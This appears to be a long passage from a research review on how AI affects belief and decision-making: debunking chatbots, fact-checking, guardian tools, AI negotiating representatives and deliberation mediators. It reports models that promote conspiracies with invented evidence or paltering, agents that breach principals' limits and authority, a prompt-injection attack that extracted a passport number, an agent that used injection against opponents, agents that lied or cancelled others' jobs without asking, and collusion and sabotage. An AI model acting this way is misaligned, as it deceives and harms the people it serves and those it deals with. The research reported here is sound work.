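Later experiments have tried to find out why it works. *Just the Facts* (2026) compared several versions of the dialogue. Belief fell by 11.6 points when the chatbot had no instruction to persuade, by 11.9 when the researchers presented the exchange as a debate, and by 9.1 when they told participants that the AI would try to change their minds. None of these versions was detectably weaker than the standard one. Only removing the facts clearly weakened the effect. An honest assistant can therefore be open about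 its aim and still change people's minds.

An assistant may be less effective at correcting beliefs if it discloses that it is an AI. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the method worked equally well whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human. But in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, which tested theories about COVID-19, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) found that belief fell by 7.9 points compared with a control group when they labelled the chatbot as AI, and by 13.8 when they labelled it as human. They excluded 87 people who doubted the human label, which may have affected the comparison, although the two sets of participants had similar beliefs at the start. A trustworthy assistant couldn't use the human label, even if it works better, because that would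 deceive its users.

Facts are scarce just after a shocking event, when new conspiracy theories spread fastest. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) had people discuss such theories with an AI chatbot within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Belief in the theories fell by about 7 points more than among people who chatted with the AI about something else, and by about 6 points more than among people who read a list of the known facts, so the conversation itself seems to help. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the chatbot relied less on evidence and more on urging caution and asking questions.

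Evidence that the effect carried over to later events was mixed. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, people who had taken part in the debunking dialogue were less likely to think that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. The Kirk dialogues had no detectable effect on beliefs about an attack on a Michigan church a few weeks later, though those participants scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs.

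### Whether truth has an advantage

The same method can spread conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had a chatbot argue for or against it. In the first of four experiments, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against it. The difference in size between the two effects was not statistically significant. Participants rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger, and the chatbot as more collaborative, when it promoted the theory. The standard GPT-4o, which has safeguards, was about as effective in both directions.

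Truth had some advantages over falsehood. When the chatbot argued against a theory, 16 per cent of people shifted their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for the theory. When the researchers told misled participants what had happened and had the AI rebut its false claims, belief fell to 5.8 points below its starting level. But the researchers corrected everyone immediately, while a real manipulator's victims may never see a correction.

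In the third experiment, the researchers told the chatbot to use only accurate arguments. Its power to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two thirds, to 4.6 points, while its power to debunk them stayed about the same. The fall was partly because in 15 per cent of conversations the chatbot never really argued for the theory, and often argued against it. The remaining effect came mostly from what the researchers call paltering, which is using true statements to create a false impression. Paltering is a problem for highlighters and fact-checkers because an argument can mislead even when every sentence in it is accurate.

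In the last experiment, the researchers told four newer models that they could invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to promote a theory. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build models that resist such instructions, but in early 2026 most had not, and a propagandist can choose a model that complies.

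The same experiment asked people to write a social media post about their theory. The share who said they would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it. No model that argued for a theory raised that share by more than 9 points. People seem more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe, which should slow the spread of false claims somewhat. However, people only stated their intentions about mock posts, which the researchers did not ask them to publish.

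People talking to a chatbot can't rely on their own sense of what is convincing to protect them, because an assistant that corrects their beliefs can feel much the same as one that misleads them. Participants who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, so building trust in assistants in general would also make the misleading ones more effective.

### When the fact-check is wrong

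Most debunking experiments use claims on which the AI is right, although a real assistant will sometimes be wrong. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes an experiment in which the AI's fact-checks were always correct, and users' accuracy rose from 63.3 to 80.0 per cent.

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, found that fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5 did not, on average, help people tell true political headlines from false ones. They gave 2,159 Americans 40 headlines, half of them true, and showed some participants ChatGPT's checks. It rejected 90 per cent of the false headlines, but it confirmed only 15 per cent of the true ones, called 20 per cent of them false and gave uncertain answers on the rest. Checks written by humans widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by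 18 percentage points.

Some of the fact-checks did harm that the averages don't show. When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, belief in it fell by 12.8 points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by 9.1 points, perhaps because readers took the lack of a rejection as mild support. Current models are far more accurate than ChatGPT 3.5, so these mistakes should be rarer, but people may not be any better at catching them. *Beyond Detection* (2025) reports that a newer AI fact-checking system was as persuasive as experts when it was right, but that its mistakes misled people even if a human fact-check appeared beside them.

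One response, which *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for, is to collect the person's judgement and the AI's separately and then combine them. Someone who has already seen the AI's verdict tends to repeat its mistakes, so their agreement adds little evidence. If the person answers first, both they and the software can use a disagreement as a sign that the claim needs a closer look.

### Briefings, reflection aids and guardians

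An assistant could also brief a user before a decision, so that a manipulator doesn't choose which facts and options they consider. Forethought sketches a "deep briefing" tool that would work like an expert chief of staff. It would ask the user about the decision, read relevant emails and documents, and look up what happened in similar cases. Then it would work out who has a stake in the outcome, test the options for weak points and write a short brief. Users could expand any part of the brief or rerun the analysis with different assumptions.

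Suppose a salesperson tells the café owner that a lease on a second site must be signed today. A good brief would compare the rent with similar premises, point out that the salesperson earns a commission, and list waiting a week as an option. But a brief could also be as misleading as the salesperson if it palters (misleads with true statements) or leaves out an option. Forethought expects people to check the results at first. The main difficulties it sees are gathering all the relevant information, some of which is hard to put into words, and analysing unusual situations reliably.

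Its "reflection scaffolding" is for decisions that go wrong for reasons other than missing information. The assistant would mostly listen, ask questions and push back where something seemed wrong, to help the café owner separate wanting a second branch from feeling that a successful owner ought to have one. It would need to recognise a mental health crisis and refer the person to an expert.

A "guardian angel", or guardian coach, would run in the background of a user's email, chats and documents, watching for risky actions and signs that the user is tired or rushed. Depending on the danger, it could do nothing, show a small visual cue, ask a question or give an explicit warning. With the user's permission, it could also alert someone they trust. If an email apparently from a supplier demanded payment to a new account within the hour, the guardian might suggest ringing the supplier on a number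 the user already had.

False alarms are a bigger problem for a guardian than for a briefing tool, because serious mistakes are rare. Suppose someone takes 1,000 actions a week on a computer and one is a serious mistake. A guardian that caught 90 per cent of mistakes and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of harmless actions would still give about ten false alarms a week, and only about one alert in twelve would point to a real mistake. Most people would soon switch it off or stop reading the alerts.

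Much less has been built for this function than for the other two. Many people already use ordinary chatbots for briefings and for talking problems through, and Forethought concedes that specialised tools may be no better. It considers a full guardian feasible but a major software project, and suggests starting with something narrower, such as a plugin that catches angry emails before they go out. A guardian would also hold an unusually detailed record of when its user is tired, upset or easily rushed. Forethought wants that data kept on the user's own device where possible, because closely related tools could manipulate people.

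### Reasoning without the assistant

The more judging an assistant does, the less practice its user gets. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses the term "belief offloading" for cases such as accepting a claim mainly because an AI endorsed it. This isn't always bad, since people accept most of what they know from doctors, teachers and reference books, and a reliable assistant may well judge better than its user. It becomes dangerous when the assistant is unavailable, wrong or under someone else's control, because the user then has to rely on their own weakened judgement.

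*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect in 67 people over four weeks. In each of three sessions, they judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they were using it. But their accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because they missed more fakes.

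That decline is weaker evidence of lost skill than it looks. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any AI help, fell by only 6.8 points, which could be due to chance. Participants may have been tired by the end of a session, or still waiting for the chatbot to tell them the answer. No group did the same tasks without AI, so the study can't separate the chatbot's effect from the effects of boredom or harder items. The study does show that a month of accurate help taught people little they could use by themselves.

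Randomised trials give firmer evidence of short-term harm. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 1,222 people did better at tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension while they had AI, then did worse and gave up more often without it. The paper suggests that instant answers teach people to expect not to struggle. It is unknown whether this effect builds up over years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Gerlich linking frequent AI use with weaker critical thinking, but that is a correlation, and people who find critical thinking hard may use AI more. The 2026 paper concludes that nobody has yet established that conversational AI causes lasting cognitive offloading.

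The assistant's design probably matters. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) argues that reliance need not be harmful if people keep working on problems themselves while help is available. In Rani and colleagues' study, people tended to do better unaided if their chatbot had asked guiding questions, and worse if it had given away the answer at the start. These correlations were exploratory, and the guiding questions seemed, if anything, to make people slightly less accurate during the conversation.

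Making people think can therefore conflict with protecting them quickly. Compulsory written replies showed no clear benefit in the *AI Watchdog* trial, where people were busy with another task. If a user is reading the news at leisure, an assistant could ask for their verdict on a claim before giving its own, but it should warn them at once if they are about to send money to a stranger.

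## AI representatives that bargain and act for one person

Even a well-timed warning reaches someone who is already under pressure. An AI representative can act for its principal, the person or organisation it serves, so it could face the pressure instead. How much it can do alone depends on the authority its principal gives it.

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI help by who makes the final move. An advisor suggests a move, which the user can accept, change or ignore. A coach waits for the user to draft a move and then comments on it. A delegate makes the move itself, and the user cannot veto it. Only the delegate is fully a representative, but authority can be divided more finely than this. A café owner who wants a second site could let software question the landlord but make no offers, let it offer up to £2,000 a month, or let it sign the lease.

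An advisor without formal authority can still have a lot of influence. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with an AI agent that the researchers had randomly assigned to favour a particular option. The analysts chose that option 86 per cent of the time. Approval can also become a formality. Anthropic reports that people sometimes stop paying attention when an agent asks permission for every step, and its coding agent can now ask them to approve a whole plan instead.

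### Protection and a new weakness

Suppose the landlord sends the café owner a sixty-page lease at five o'clock and says that another tenant will sign in the morning. The owner's AI representative can read the whole lease immediately, ask for evidence of the other tenant, and answer the landlord's seventh message as patiently as the first. It then sends the owner a short note giving the rent, how long the lease runs, and the clause that makes it hard to leave early. The owner still has to decide, but doesn't have to spend the evening dealing with the landlord's flattery and false deadlines first.

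Using an AI representative creates a new weakness, because anyone who manipulates the representative also affects the person it acts for. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), staff goaded an AI shopkeeper into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* talked another AI agent into giving away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

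Those customers were mostly amusing themselves, but a serious manipulator would have two advantages. First, a trick that works on one copy of a model will probably work on many other people's copies, whereas a con artist has to win over each human victim separately. Second, the principal may see only the representative's summary, so if the landlord has misled the representative, the principal hears the landlord's claims from a source they trust.

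### Learning what the principal wants

A representative can't protect someone's interests without knowing what they are. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes three ways to find out: interviewing the person, building a profile from data they already produce, and asking further questions when something important comes up.

Interviews are quick but leave a lot out. In December 2025, for Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each, then bought and sold belongings for them. One agent judged its principal's taste well but bought them a snowboard identical to the one they already owned, because nobody had told it that they didn't need another.

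A sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), measured the problem. Employees brought in books to exchange, talked to Claude for five minutes about what they liked to read, and ranked ten books themselves. Their agents' rankings agreed with their own on 61 per cent of pairs of books, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but found that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about people, and much less because they traded badly.

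Passive data, such as search histories, social media posts and old chatbot conversations, can fill in what people forget to mention. But it also records what others manipulated them into doing. If the café owner often buys equipment late at night after seeing a countdown timer, a representative using this data may treat that as a preference and keep making such purchases. Like a guardian's records, the owner's profile could also help someone manipulate them. Forethought regards the risk of surveillance and exploitation as a major unsolved problem for tools that use such data.

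Under Forethought's design, the representative consults its principal when a question is important enough and it isn't confident of the answer. Forethought gives no formula, but a simple rule would compare the expected cost of a mistake with the cost of an interruption. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the principal would reject a three-year lease, and signing it against their wishes would cost £5,000, the expected cost is £500 and the representative should ask. If there is a 30 per cent chance of choosing the wrong £20 doormat, the expected cost is £6 and it probably shouldn't ask.

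This rule fails when the representative is confident but wrong, because it then doesn't ask. The wording of a question can also steer the answer, as the analysts' 86 per cent figure suggests. A representative that learns from its principal's approval may also become sycophantic, for instance by reporting every deal as a triumph. Forethought says nobody has yet worked out how to get AI to serve a person's deeper interests instead of their immediate satisfaction.

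### Testing for the duties of a human agent

Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of American law, a human agent must be loyal to the client, stay within the authority the client has given, keep the client's confidences, and be candid and diligent. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) turns these duties into SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a test that applies automatic checks to 1,764 simulated negotiations over refunds, medical bills, second-hand sales and similar matters.

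In each negotiation, a language model bargains for a simulated principal against a scripted opponent. The principal sets a limit, which is the worst deal it will accept, and a range of offers above the limit that the model must check with the principal first. The model also receives private facts that it should not reveal. In 30 per cent of situations the principal tightens the limit partway through, and in 10 per cent of negotiations no acceptable deal exists, so the model should walk away.

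Liu tested 17 freely downloadable models. The table gives the range across models for the main failures.

| Duty | Failure | Share of negotiations |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Agreeing to a deal below the principal's limit | 1–26% |
| Authority | Accepting an offer or sharing a document without the required approval | 2–23% |
| Confidentiality | Revealing the principal's limit | 2–80% |
| Candour | Asking the principal to approve an amount the opponent hadn't offered | 0–27% |
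| Diligence | Not escalating when an institution refuses to move | 25–93% of such cases |

The main score, faithful success, requires the right outcome and no breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. The models scored between 6 and 75 per cent. A simple rule-based program scored 92 per cent, although Liu wrote it with some knowledge of how the scenarios worked. Of the 13,755 agreements the models reached, 48 per cent involved at least one breach, so a principal can't infer from a completed deal that the representative behaved properly.

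Revealing the limit was the most common failure in many models, and it is expensive. Liu measures the principal's gain as (deal − limit) ÷ (best achievable deal − limit). If the café owner won't sell an old espresso machine for less than £400, and a faithful agent could get £600, a sale at £540 scores 0.7 and a sale at £400 scores zero. The rule-following program averaged 0.70. When Liu added one sentence disclosing the limit, its score fell to zero, because the opponent then offered the limit and refused to go higher. The best-scoring language model made this mistake in a dispute over an internet bill, when it asked for $165 but mentioned that it needed at least $145. The company paid $145. Liu's opponent is harsher than real AI negotiators, which often fail to exploit a limit they have learned.

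The results partly support the hope that software resists pressure better than people do. False deadlines and invented legal limits had no detectable effect on the number of breaches, though Liu did not test people for comparison. Prompt injection, in which the opponent hides an instruction to the AI inside an ordinary message, raised the share of negotiations with a breach by 16 percentage points. One model disclosed its principal's passport number and home address in response to a message posing as an automated compliance check. A person would probably have questioned why a refund required a passport, though they might have given in to a false deadline.

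Better instructions may not solve this. Liu tried remedies on only one model, and giving it a checklist of duties made no detectable difference. Code that blocked unauthorised agreements stopped nearly all of them but didn't stop the model from revealing secrets. A set of safeguards from another benchmark reduced breaches but also cut the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 59 to 26 per cent. Liu did not test the leading commercial models and ran the tested models with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so the best representatives available now would probably score higher.

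### The help people prefer

Zhu and colleagues tested how people use an advisor, a coach and a delegate. They put 243 people into groups of three to trade coloured chips that were worth different, private amounts to each player. Each group played one game with each kind of help, all provided by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Players decided on every turn whether to use the help.

Afterwards, 44 per cent said they would choose the advisor if they played again, 19 per cent the delegate, 15 per cent the coach and 21 per cent none of them. Many who chose the advisor said they liked keeping control.

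The delegate seemed to produce better results. In an earlier experiment, groups without AI achieved 53.7 per cent of the largest possible joint gain. Access to a delegate added an estimated 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the coach and 0.6 for the advisor. But the delegate's advantage was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for making three comparisons (p = 0.10). The estimate also looks rather high, because it implies that groups with a delegate reached about 62 per cent. People used the delegate for only about half their offers, and the same AI reached 59.5 per cent in simulations where it took the place of all three people.

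The researchers attribute the result to people filtering out good suggestions. Advisor users changed 29 per cent of the offers they had asked the AI to write, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only 30.5 per cent of coach users changed an offer after hearing the criticism. The time limit also favoured the delegate. Players had 60 seconds to make an offer and the AI took about ten of them, which left advisor and coach users less time to think.

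Filtering hurts results in a game where the chips have fixed values and the AI trades well. In ordinary life, a change to the AI's offer may reflect information the AI lacks, such as the café owner's wish to stay on good terms with a landlord who is also a neighbour. Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the AI prepares a move, holds it briefly, then makes it unless the user objects. This would help defend against manipulation, because the owner could review a lease after the landlord had stopped pressing for an answer, but it would fail if the owner stopped checking the prepared moves.

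### Agents that bargain with other agents

Once the landlord has a representative too, the two programs may negotiate with no person present. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues studied this in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) with a contest in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. The agents held 180,098 negotiations over matters such as the price of a chair, a tenancy and a job offer.

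Friendly agents did better overall because they reached more deals, though they earned fewer points per deal than colder agents. Forceful agents got better terms but more often failed to reach a deal. In the negotiations over several issues, the agent that earned the most points prepared at length beforehand and hid its reasoning from the other side, and it also left its opponents satisfied.

One of the agents that took the most value for itself used prompt injection to make opponents reveal their bargaining positions. It then objected to any offer below what they had revealed they would give. Opposing agents rated it among the worst to deal with, which counted against it in the contest. In a one-off sale, though, the seller may not care how the buyer's agent rates it.

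In Project Deal, Anthropic gave each participant's agent $100 to spend and let the agents negotiate sales of real belongings without consulting anyone. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants on average rated the deals about as fair as possible, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service. But all the participants were Anthropic employees who had volunteered and were trading with colleagues, so nobody had much reason to cheat.

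Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal and colleagues, 2025) was a simulated market in which AI agents acted for customers and businesses. The best models came close to the ideal result when they could search perfectly, but did much worse as the number of options grew. All of them strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better offers. A seller who knows this can exploit it by replying first, without lying to the customer's agent.

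### Better terms for richer users

If better models negotiate better deals, people who can afford them may gain at everyone else's expense. Anthropic secretly tested whether better models have this advantage during Project Deal by running extra versions of the market. In two of these, it randomly gave some people its strongest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, and others its smallest, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so these differences were roughly 12 or 13 per cent. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65 in one version of the market, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another.

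People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. They rated their deals about as fair as the Opus users did (4.06 and 4.05 on a scale where 4 is even). Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference, so a careful user can't easily make up for a weaker model.

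This objection is serious, but people already bargain on unequal terms. A tenant facing a property company's lawyers alone might do better with a mediocre representative than with none, even if the company has a better one. The trial didn't test this, because it compared two models and included no one bargaining for themselves. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Virtual Agent Economies* that markets run by agents could worsen inequality, and suggest auctions as a fairer way to allocate resources. But auctions favour whoever has the most to spend, unless people start with similar budgets. Public bodies could also offer everyone a competent representative, or bar companies from bargaining with customers using a better model than the customers have, though such a ban would be hard to enforce.

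### Loyalty to the provider

The company that makes an AI representative may have interests that conflict with the user's. It could earn commission from sellers, sell advertising, or supply the agents on both sides of a deal. Law firms generally can't act for both sides in a dispute, but a landlord and a tenant could easily use agents from the same AI company without knowing it.

The law does little to prevent this. The *Restatement* treats a computer program as its user's tool, not as an agent, so the program owes nobody any duties. Its maker owes the user loyalty only if a contract, statute or court imposes that duty. Yet nearly every American state has adopted a law under which two programs can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed what they did, so a user can be bound by a representative that has no legal duty of loyalty to them. Because of these laws, Anthropic's statement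 after Project Deal that the legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet" is slightly too strong.

Testers could check a representative for favouritism with a swap test, in which they switch which of two equally good suppliers pays the representative's maker a commission and see whether its choice changes. Swap tests can't detect arrangements that testers don't know about, so makers would also have to disclose who pays them.

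### Cheating through a machine

A representative can also manipulate people on its principal's behalf. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported, which made lying profitable. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about three quarters when they had to give a machine an explicit rule for what to report. When they could instead set the machine a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, fewer than 20 per cent were honest.

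"Get me the best price" is an instruction of that kind. A café owner who would be ashamed to invent a rival offer could give it without guilt and never learn that the AI representative had invented one. Köbis and colleagues also found that language models were much more likely than people to follow an instruction to cheat outright. Specific prohibitions reduced the cheating but usually didn't eliminate it.

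The effects of using such systems for years are less clear. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, list the effect of delegation on honesty and cooperation as an open question. A complete log of what a representative said would make lies easier to prove than in a spoken negotiation, which might discourage them. Representatives can also make false statements when the people they act for are honest. In Project Deal, an agent apologised for a late reply by saying it had been busy moving house.

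### Private agents and shared resources

AI representatives that each serve their own user well may still produce a poor result for the group. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, one for each user, with a single agent that served everyone. The comparison covered five models and 77 scenarios in which users shared a computing budget, a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking.

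The separate agents did worse in all four settings, even when they could send each other messages. With the shared computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, compared with 64 per cent for the single agent. As teams grew from four to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking, while Opus 5 agents never did.

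Much of the failure came from poor coordination rather than selfishness. In the group orders and bookings, one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that placed the final order was almost always sent this request, but in a third to a half of cases it committed before the message reached it. When the researchers blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, it honoured the request in 73 per cent of the Opus 5 cases that had previously failed, compared with 46 per cent when they simply reran those cases. At the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the single agent's 84.3 per cent.

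These results are a good argument for shared rules, but a weaker one against private representatives. The study did not include groups of people making the same arrangements without AI, who might also have done badly. A single agent is also an unrealistic alternative when users are rivals, since each would have to tell it everything and trust it to be fair. Neutral mediators between bargainers are one attempted compromise. The problem is harder when the shared system has no operator who can impose a fix.

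Representatives that all run on the same model can also coordinate poorly. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between two services that could complete eight jobs in total. In all five models tested, agents that received identical information left some of that capacity unused. Giving each agent a different random number reduced the loss, because the agents no longer reasoned from the same starting point. Identical representatives in a city might similarly all request the same appointment, even though each request is reasonable on its own. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures among groups of Claude agents, as well as collusion and sabotage.

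### Whether a platform may refuse a user's agent

A shop that can turn away a customer's representative can make the customer face its sales pitch in person. American law gives platforms considerable power to turn representatives away. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company broke the law against computer hacking by continuing to use people's Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop, even though the users had given permission.

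Amazon made a similar argument when it sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop for them. Amazon complained that the agent did not identify itself, and Perplexity replied that a user's agent should have the same rights as the user. In March 2026 a federal judge in California issued a preliminary order against Perplexity, but the appeals court soon put it on hold. Neither decision was a final ruling on whether a customer's permission is enough.

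Platforms have some good reasons to object. An agent compromised by prompt injection could empty a customer's account, and a shop can't easily distinguish thousands of legitimate agents from an attack. But Amazon also sells advertising, which a shopping agent may ignore, and has its own shopping software. A rule that required agents to identify themselves, and let platforms exclude them only for security reasons, would address these security concerns without protecting Amazon's advertising.

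European Union banking law offers a precedent for requiring businesses to admit AI representatives. Banks must let licensed companies see a customer's payment account, or make payments from it, if the customer agrees, and they can't refuse merely because the company is a competitor. The rule depends on regulators who grant and can withdraw the licences. No comparable body yet decides which shopping or negotiating agents are safe to admit.

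## Group deliberation with AI mediators and AI representatives

A landlord and a tenant can each send an AI representative to bargain, but a town deciding whether to run free night buses needs one decision for everybody. A manipulator could distort that decision by claiming a consensus that doesn't exist, or by persuading drivers that bus users want to ban cars from the centre.

Deliberation, in which members of a group exchange views and reasons before deciding, can defend against manipulation because it replaces guesses about the group's opinion with evidence. If residents know that most drivers and most bus users would accept a weekend service, it is harder to convince either side that the other will never compromise. But this works only if the participants are real residents, their views are reported accurately, and people see the result and believe it.

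### Polis and its use in Taiwan

Polis is free software for consulting large numbers of people. An organiser posts a question, and participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. Nobody can reply to a statement, so there is little to gain from starting an argument. The software compares everyone's votes, places people who voted alike close together on a map, and divides them into clusters, so participants don't have to say which side they are on.

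Polis then looks for statements that win support in every cluster, which is a form of bridging. For each cluster, it estimates the chance that a member agrees as (agree votes + 1) ÷ (all votes + 2), and it multiplies the estimates. Suppose 80 residents fall into one cluster and 20 into another. "Night buses should be free for everyone" gets 78 agree votes in the first and 2 in the second, so 80 per cent of residents support it, but its score is only 0.13 (79/82 × 3/22). "The council should start with a weekend service" gets 56 agree votes in the first and 14 in the second, so only 70 per cent of residents support it, but its score is higher, at 0.47.

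The best-known use of Polis was in Taiwan, where volunteers from the civic technology group g0v ran a consultation process called vTaiwan with the government. In 2015 they used Polis to ask how the law should treat Uber. Participants at first split into supporters and opponents, but both groups came to support statements on matters such as passenger insurance and fair competition with taxis. A yes-or-no poll on Uber would have missed this agreement. Officials discussed the results with Uber and the taxi trade in public, and the government drew on them when it wrote new rules. Because participants chose to take part, the results couldn't show how common each view was in Taiwan as a whole.

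Polis can only find compromises that a participant has already written down, because it analyses how people vote on statements, not what the statements mean. A language model can read people's reasons and draft a compromise that none of them had thought of.

### How the Habermas Machine works

Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator for group deliberation. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on British political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

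A group usually has five members. Each spends five minutes privately writing a short opinion. One language model drafts possible group statements based on all the opinions. A second model, the personalised reward model, predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the drafts. The software then combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election to choose which drafts to show the group.

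The participants rank these drafts themselves, and each writes a private criticism of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to draft revised statements and runs another simulated election. Participants rank the revised drafts, then choose between the original winner and the revised one. The round takes about 15 minutes, and participants never talk to one another.

### The 2024 trial

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six, with one member of each group acting as the mediator. The mediators received training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. The machine's statements were longer (126 words on average, against 105), but participants endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found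 them clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view. The human mediators were not professionals, and professionals might have done better.

The private criticisms improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement 64 to 68 per cent of the time. To test whether people just preferred the latest statement, the researchers had another 245 participants compare revisions by a machine that had seen their criticisms with revisions by one that hadn't. Participants ranked the revisions based on their criticisms higher.

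Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of members on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, and the share of unanimous groups in one set rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. However, participants reported no change in their view after 60.3 per cent of rounds.

Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement did not change, so seeing others' opinions was not enough to bring a group together. This is evidence against the simplest argument for deliberation as a defence, that people are divided mainly because they misjudge one another. But nobody was trying to mislead these groups, and the researchers measured members' own positions, not their beliefs about everyone else's. The trial therefore can't show whether people who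 know their group's opinion are harder to deceive about it.

A mediator that wins approval by siding with the majority would be a poor defence for everyone else. The researchers used software to estimate how heavily each statement drew on the minority's opinions. Minorities made up 29 per cent of a divided group on average, and their opinions had an estimated weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. Even so, the majority grew more often than the minority did, in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds compared with 20 to 26 per cent.

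The last experiment was an online citizens' assembly of 200 people, recruited to match the British population, who met for an hour a week for three weeks. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Opinion on Brexit did not change. Unlike most citizens' assemblies, this one heard no expert witnesses.

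### Participation, quality and equality

The political scientist James Fishkin argues that democratic methods struggle to combine mass participation, careful deliberation and political equality. A referendum gives everyone an equal vote but doesn't require voters to deliberate. An online forum can have many participants and plenty of argument, but organised groups can dominate it. A citizens' assembly gives its members equal time to think, but only a few people can attend. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) examines whether systems like the Habermas Machine could ease this conflict.

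The simulated election gives every predicted ranking the same weight. It also ignores how strongly people claim to feel, so nobody gains by exaggerating their enthusiasm. But participants have an equal say only if the predictions are equally accurate for everyone. If the model often mispredicts the rankings of people who write in non-standard English, their real preferences have less influence on the result. One remedy would be to let participants see and correct their predicted rankings.

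Participation is harder to judge, because the trial used groups of about five people at most. Current models can read thousands of opinions at once, but a statement that thousands of people endorse may have very little content. It would also be hard to check that the model hadn't invented some of the opinions in its summary. Tessler and colleagues suggest working in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would find common ground at each table, then within clusters of ten tables, then among the clusters. Residents could inspect the statement at every stage. However, this process might lose objections held by scattered minorities. If 100 people share an objection and one sits at each table, every table's statement might omit it, and it would never reach the second stage.

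The machine does not improve the opinions it receives. If most of a group already believes a false claim about night buses, the machine's statement may present that claim as common ground. The 2026 paper proposes giving participants an AI assistant that supplies balanced information and helps them express their views. It also warns that such one-to-one coaching carries its own risk of manipulation.

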